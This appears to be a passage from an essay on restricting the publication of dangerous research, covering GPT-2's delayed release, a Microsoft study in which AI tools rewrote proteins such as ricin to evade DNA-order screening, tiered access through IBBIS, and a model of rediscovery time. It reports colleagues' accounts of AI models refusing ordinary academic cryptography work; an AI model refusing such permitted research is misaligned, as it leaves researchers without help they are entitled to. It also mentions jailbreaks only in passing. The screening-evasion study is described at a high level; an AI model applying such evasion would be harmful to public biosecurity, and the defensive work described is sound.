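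That August two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, interviewed one of them, Aaron Gokaslan. The students wanted to prove that the model was easy to copy, so withholding it was futile. Gokaslan also pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI had waited several months.

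The copy appeared before OpenAI released its largest model in November, which supports the students' argument. But they worked from a published paper and still needed about six months. Their success is good evidence that withholding weights gains little time when the method is public, but much weaker evidence about the effect of withholding the method.

Some of the argument over GPT-2 was about openness more than danger. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delayed release, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a similar model in full, he accepted that it carried dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness.

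### Tiered access to protein designs

The best recent example of controlled access comes from a paper that *Science* published on 2 October 2025. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI design tools could rewrite proteins such as the poison ricin so that the screening software no longer recognised them. They worked entirely on computers, so they did not show that the altered proteins would still be poisonous.

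According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team began the project in late 2023 and kept it confidential for about two years. It spent ten months of that time working with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to find weaknesses and improve the screening software. It published only after the improvements were in wide use.

The paper still posed a risk because its data could help someone defeat the screening. Government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts advised the team and disagreed about how much to release. Some wanted full transparency so that others could repeat the work. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

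IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard. A researcher who wants access gives a name, an employer and an intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and can pass the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave it an endowment to fund this permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed one like it before.

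In 2012, the World Health Organization's meeting on H5N1 could not agree on who would choose the recipients of the bird flu methods or what qualifications to require. IBBIS has an answer to both questions, but its case was easier because the screening companies already had their fix, so a leak would do less harm than a leak of the bird flu methods. Microsoft, one of the parties, gives no number of applications or refusals in its account and mentions no appeal.

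### When publication helps the defender

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, offered a way to compare these cases by asking whether a publication does more to help attackers cause harm or to help defenders prevent it.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are therefore capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Within a release, the scientific idea is most useful to strong teams that narrowly missed it, the code helps weaker teams, and the trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

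Defenders gain from a paper if it alerts them to a danger they had missed, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and above all if a solution exists and can spread cheaply. A software company can often write a patch in weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in mechanical locks, described by a researcher in 2003, that let someone work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only full remedy was to replace the system. At the far extreme, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

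The table applies their questions to three kinds of result. Their paper discusses viruses and AI directly, while the entries for ciphers are based on the history of cryptography.

| | Attack on a cipher in wide use | Method for making a virus spread | AI method for imitating a person's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Programmers, if the attack is cheap to run | Trained virologists with a laboratory | Almost anyone, if the code and weights are public |
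| What would fix the weakness | A new cipher | A vaccine or drug, if scientists can develop one | Other ways of checking identity |
| How fast the fix spreads | Over years, and not to messages already intercepted | Over months or years | Slowly, because people must change their habits |
| What defenders learn from full details | Which ciphers to replace, and how to design better ones | Which changes to look for in wild viruses | How to build a detector, which attackers may learn to evade |

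A flawed cipher is much harder to fix than ordinary software, but easier to fix than people's vulnerability to a virus. This supports publishing attacks on ciphers that nobody relies on yet, and delaying publication when a cipher is already widely used. The defensive case for publishing is weakest for virus research, unless a treatment is within reach.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often be closer to the virus than to software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no company can patch that habit. Detectors may help, but screening everyone's calls would be expensive and intrusive. The team behind Grover, a fake news generator built for research, found that articles which had slipped past its detector once were harder to catch afterwards.

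They concluded, tentatively, that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. This is plausible for the impersonation tools they had in mind. It is less plausible for a method of making a chatbot ignore its safety rules, since the company that runs the chatbot can change it centrally. It is also less plausible for a model that finds software flaws, since programmers can use it to find and fix them. Because these cases differ so much, a single publication rule would not suit all AI research.

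Their framework also leaves out every benefit of publication except security. A paper that slightly helps attackers may still be worth publishing because it contributes to medicine or the economy, or lets outsiders see what a laboratory is doing.

### How much time secrecy buys

The value of withholding a result depends heavily on how soon someone else will find it. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published estimate.

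Suppose that outsiders rediscover a result at a constant rate of *r* times a year, so that the average wait is 1/*r* years. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Adding up that chance over a delay of *D* years gives the average time for which the delay keeps the result from others:

(1 − e^(−*rD*)) / *r*

If rediscovery takes three months on average, *r* is 4, and a one-year delay gains (1 − e^(−4))/4 years, or about 3 months. If rediscovery takes 16 years on average, the same delay gains 11.6 months.

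| Average wait for rediscovery | Comparable case | Gained by a one-year delay | Gained by a five-year delay | Chance it is still secret after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Estimated Chinese lag in AI, 2026 | 2.9 months | 3.0 months | 2% |
| 2 years | Key agreement, 1974–1976 | 9.4 months | 22 months | 61% |
| 3½ years | RSA-type cipher, 1973–1977 | 10.4 months | 32 months | 75% |
| 16 years | Differential cryptanalysis, 1974–1990 | 11.6 months | 52 months | 94% |

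Lengthening a publication delay gains almost nothing when others would soon rediscover the result. Extending the delay from one year to five gains less than two days in the top row, but more than three years in the bottom row.

None of the secret discoveries in cryptography was independently repeated within three months. The gap may have been almost that short for the bird flu papers, since two groups had made H5N1 spread between ferrets by the autumn of 2011 and the NSABB knew that other studies were nearly ready. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 would be another example of a short gap if both companies found the same ones.

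The calculation rests on several doubtful assumptions. A single historical gap is a poor guide to an average. The rate is unlikely to be constant in AI, where better models should raise it every few months, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of a long delay. It also assumes that secrecy reveals nothing, but the missing fission papers alerted Soviet physicists, and outsiders who know that a result exists will look harder for it.

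Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time gained. If replacing a cipher takes six months and rediscovery takes three months on average, the chance that the secret lasts until the work is done is about 14%. If rediscovery takes 16 years on average, the chance is about 97%.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this reasoning. They accept that a result is less worth hiding if attackers would discover it themselves. But they don't think researchers should publish merely because another group soon will, since every group could use the same excuse. They ask what decision a researcher would want the whole field to make. That is a fair standard for a field that can agree on a rule, but one group can make everyone else's restraint pointless, as Frédéric Joliot did in 1939 when he refused to withhold his results.

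### Reviewing early

The bird flu episode is the main argument for early review, because the NIH had asked for the experiments five years before anyone considered what to do with the results. AI companies seldom apply for grants, but they choose which problems to give their models. A company that sets a model to attack a widely used cipher knows what success would mean, so it can decide beforehand who will check the result, whom to warn and what to publish.

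Reviewing research plans would miss many dangerous results because researchers can't always predict them. The mousepox researchers did not expect their result, and a general-purpose AI model may develop abilities its developers never specifically trained it to have. The tuberculosis suspensions show that officials who judge plans by what might conceivably happen can stop useful work.

The June executive order lets developers ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. But the 30-day window comes once a company has a finished model it wants to release. At that stage the government can delay access to the model but can do little about what the company's staff have already learned from it.

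### Reviewers without a stake

Many who have screened research had an interest in the outcome. The NIH funded the bird flu studies and ran the board that reviewed them. The NSA reads foreign messages and advises on which ciphers are safe. DeepMind's managers decide whether to publish unfavorable findings about Google's products.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies this lesson to the executive order. Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Officials with security clearances would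 still make the final decision.

This would deal with the companies' influence better than with the NSA's, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already has them under contract.

Complete independence also has drawbacks. The members of the Public Cryptography Study Group lacked security clearances, so they never saw the evidence behind the NSA's case. Wallerstein thought the NSA's review worked partly because the agency understood the papers. A reviewer who knows a narrow field well has usually worked in it or hopes to. The panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers is a reasonable compromise, since its members know the field but work for many different employers.

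Reviewers don't all need to be experts. In 1976 a board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met in public twice a week while Harvard and MIT scientists explained their gene-splicing plans to non-specialists. The city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. This is good evidence that outsiders can help set safety rules, though Issues in Science and Technology presents it as evidence that scientists' own rules are never enough. Outsiders would have more trouble judging a result that officials won't let them see.

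### Deadlines and an appeal

Without a deadline, a temporary restriction can become permanent. Some secrecy orders on patents lasted for decades, and none of the few appeals to the Secretary of Commerce between 1958 and 1980 led to a ruling. The Supreme Court's rules for film censors, which required a quick decision and a prompt hearing in court, are still a good model.

Short deadlines can also produce bad decisions. The NSABB had only days to consider the 1918 influenza papers. It spent more than five weeks on its first review of the bird flu papers, but many people misunderstood how deadly Ron Fouchier's virus was even then. A sensible rule would set reviewers a short deadline and extend it only if they explain why they need more time.

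AI makes delay more harmful. If a result is rediscovered four times a year on average, the chance that someone else finds it is about 28% during a 30-day review and about 63% during a 90-day review. Rediscovery matters less if the people who can fix the weakness learn of it on the first day of review.

The June order has a time limit but no appeal, and it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer who thinks the NSA's director has wrongly designated a model can stop cooperating, but that may be risky if officials can informally delay its products. The 1981 cryptography scheme at least had a five-person committee to hear disagreements, and an author who lost could still publish.

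### A narrow scope

Vague rules have caused trouble in both fields. The NSA's claim over applications of cryptography left researchers unsure whether ordinary mathematics was legal, and the 2025 order on gain-of-function research led officials to suspend studies of tuberculosis. But precise lists leave things out. The American and European lists of dangerous agents both omitted some worrying viruses.

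A list should work better for cryptography than for biology, because the ciphers in wide use have published names and specifications. A rule could apply only to practical attacks on those ciphers. But a very narrow rule can reveal the secret. When the NSA flagged certain elliptic curves in its December 2026 advisory, outsiders immediately guessed that somebody had broken one of them.

Companies seem to be drawing the line much more broadly. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, heard from colleagues that AI models were refusing to help with ordinary academic research they would have helped with weeks earlier. While he was writing Grubbs (2026), *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on using its models for cryptography. Grubbs accepts the safety concerns as legitimate but thinks the limits could do catastrophic damage to public research and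 give the NSA the control it has wanted for fifty years.

His evidence is a handful of recent reports from colleagues, so the scale of the problem is unclear, but the danger is real. A screener who delays a paper affects one result, while a company that blocks a whole subject may prevent many that nobody would have wanted to withhold, including better ciphers.

### Controlled access in advance

The bird flu case and the protein paper together make a strong argument for deciding early how to share withheld details. In November 2011 the NSABB recommended redacting the bird flu papers, although no one had a way to share the missing details. There was still no such system when the board reversed its advice four months later. For the protein paper, Microsoft's team settled the terms for sharing the withheld details before it published. Brundage and colleagues had proposed something similar for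 AI in 2018, under which results would go only to organisations that met agreed standards of security and ethics.

Companies already give some people early access to models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the most powerful of those abilities. The executive order also provides for trusted partners. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them, and wants NIST to publish some. Without criteria, an applicant can't tell why it was rejected, and a company or official can favour friends.

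Access schemes work best when few people need the material. Perhaps a few dozen DNA companies and research groups have a use for Microsoft's data. A broken cipher could affect every bank, hospital and telephone maker, and a secret that thousands of engineers must know will not last long. Controlled access can keep such a weakness secret in the early weeks, while a few large companies prepare replacements, but not for the whole repair.

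### Work abroad

American screening has never bound foreign researchers. Joliot published in 1939, Israeli and Japanese cryptographers found the main attacks on DES, and a Dutch laboratory produced the more controversial bird flu paper. In AI, Chinese companies release strong models that anyone can download.

Others do not always find a withheld result, and they may take years. German physicists got their own measurement of carbon wrong, and academics took 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. Secrecy is often pointless because others will find the same thing, but someone should estimate how long it will take them.

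Some foreign progress may also depend on American products. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) explains that, if the accusation is true, Chinese developers built comparable systems more cheaply by using American models. Limiting access to those models might therefore slow these developers more than limiting papers would. The allegations were still unproven when Axios reported them in July, and advocates of open models worry that the government will use the allegations to restrict models that others developed independently.

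### Where AI differs

In 1980, most of the researchers whose work the NSA wanted to review were academics who published by default, so the agency could at least read the papers it hadn't reviewed once they came out. Many important AI results now come from companies that had commercial reasons to keep them private before anyone raised security concerns, and screeners who wait for manuscripts will see only what those companies choose to submit. Screening papers would therefore fall hardest on universities and the companies that share the most. Officials who want to know about dangerous results need reports of discoveries, whether or not anyone plans to publish them.

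The pace of AI research makes the older procedures hard to copy. The bird flu papers were published seven or eight months after the NSABB first saw them. AI developers today could release two or three generations of models in that time. Reviewers would have no time to invent a procedure for each case, so they would have to agree in advance on whom to call and what to ask.

The largest difference is that models now produce some of the results. When a physicist withheld a measurement in 1940, a rival needed equipment, skill and the right idea to repeat it. When a model finds an attack on a cipher, anyone with access to that model may be able to get the same attack by asking a similar question and paying for enough computing time. A company that withholds the paper but releases the model does little to prevent rediscovery, unless safeguards stop the model from repeating the work.

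The release of models and the publication of papers are legally separate but hard to manage separately, because an official who reviews a model before release is also deciding, in effect, how quickly outsiders can rediscover results that its developer has withheld. Under the June order, reviewers test models for hacking ability in general, but the text doesn't require them to check whether a model can reproduce a particular secret. They could add such a test without reading any manuscripts, but the developer would have to tell them what it had withheld.
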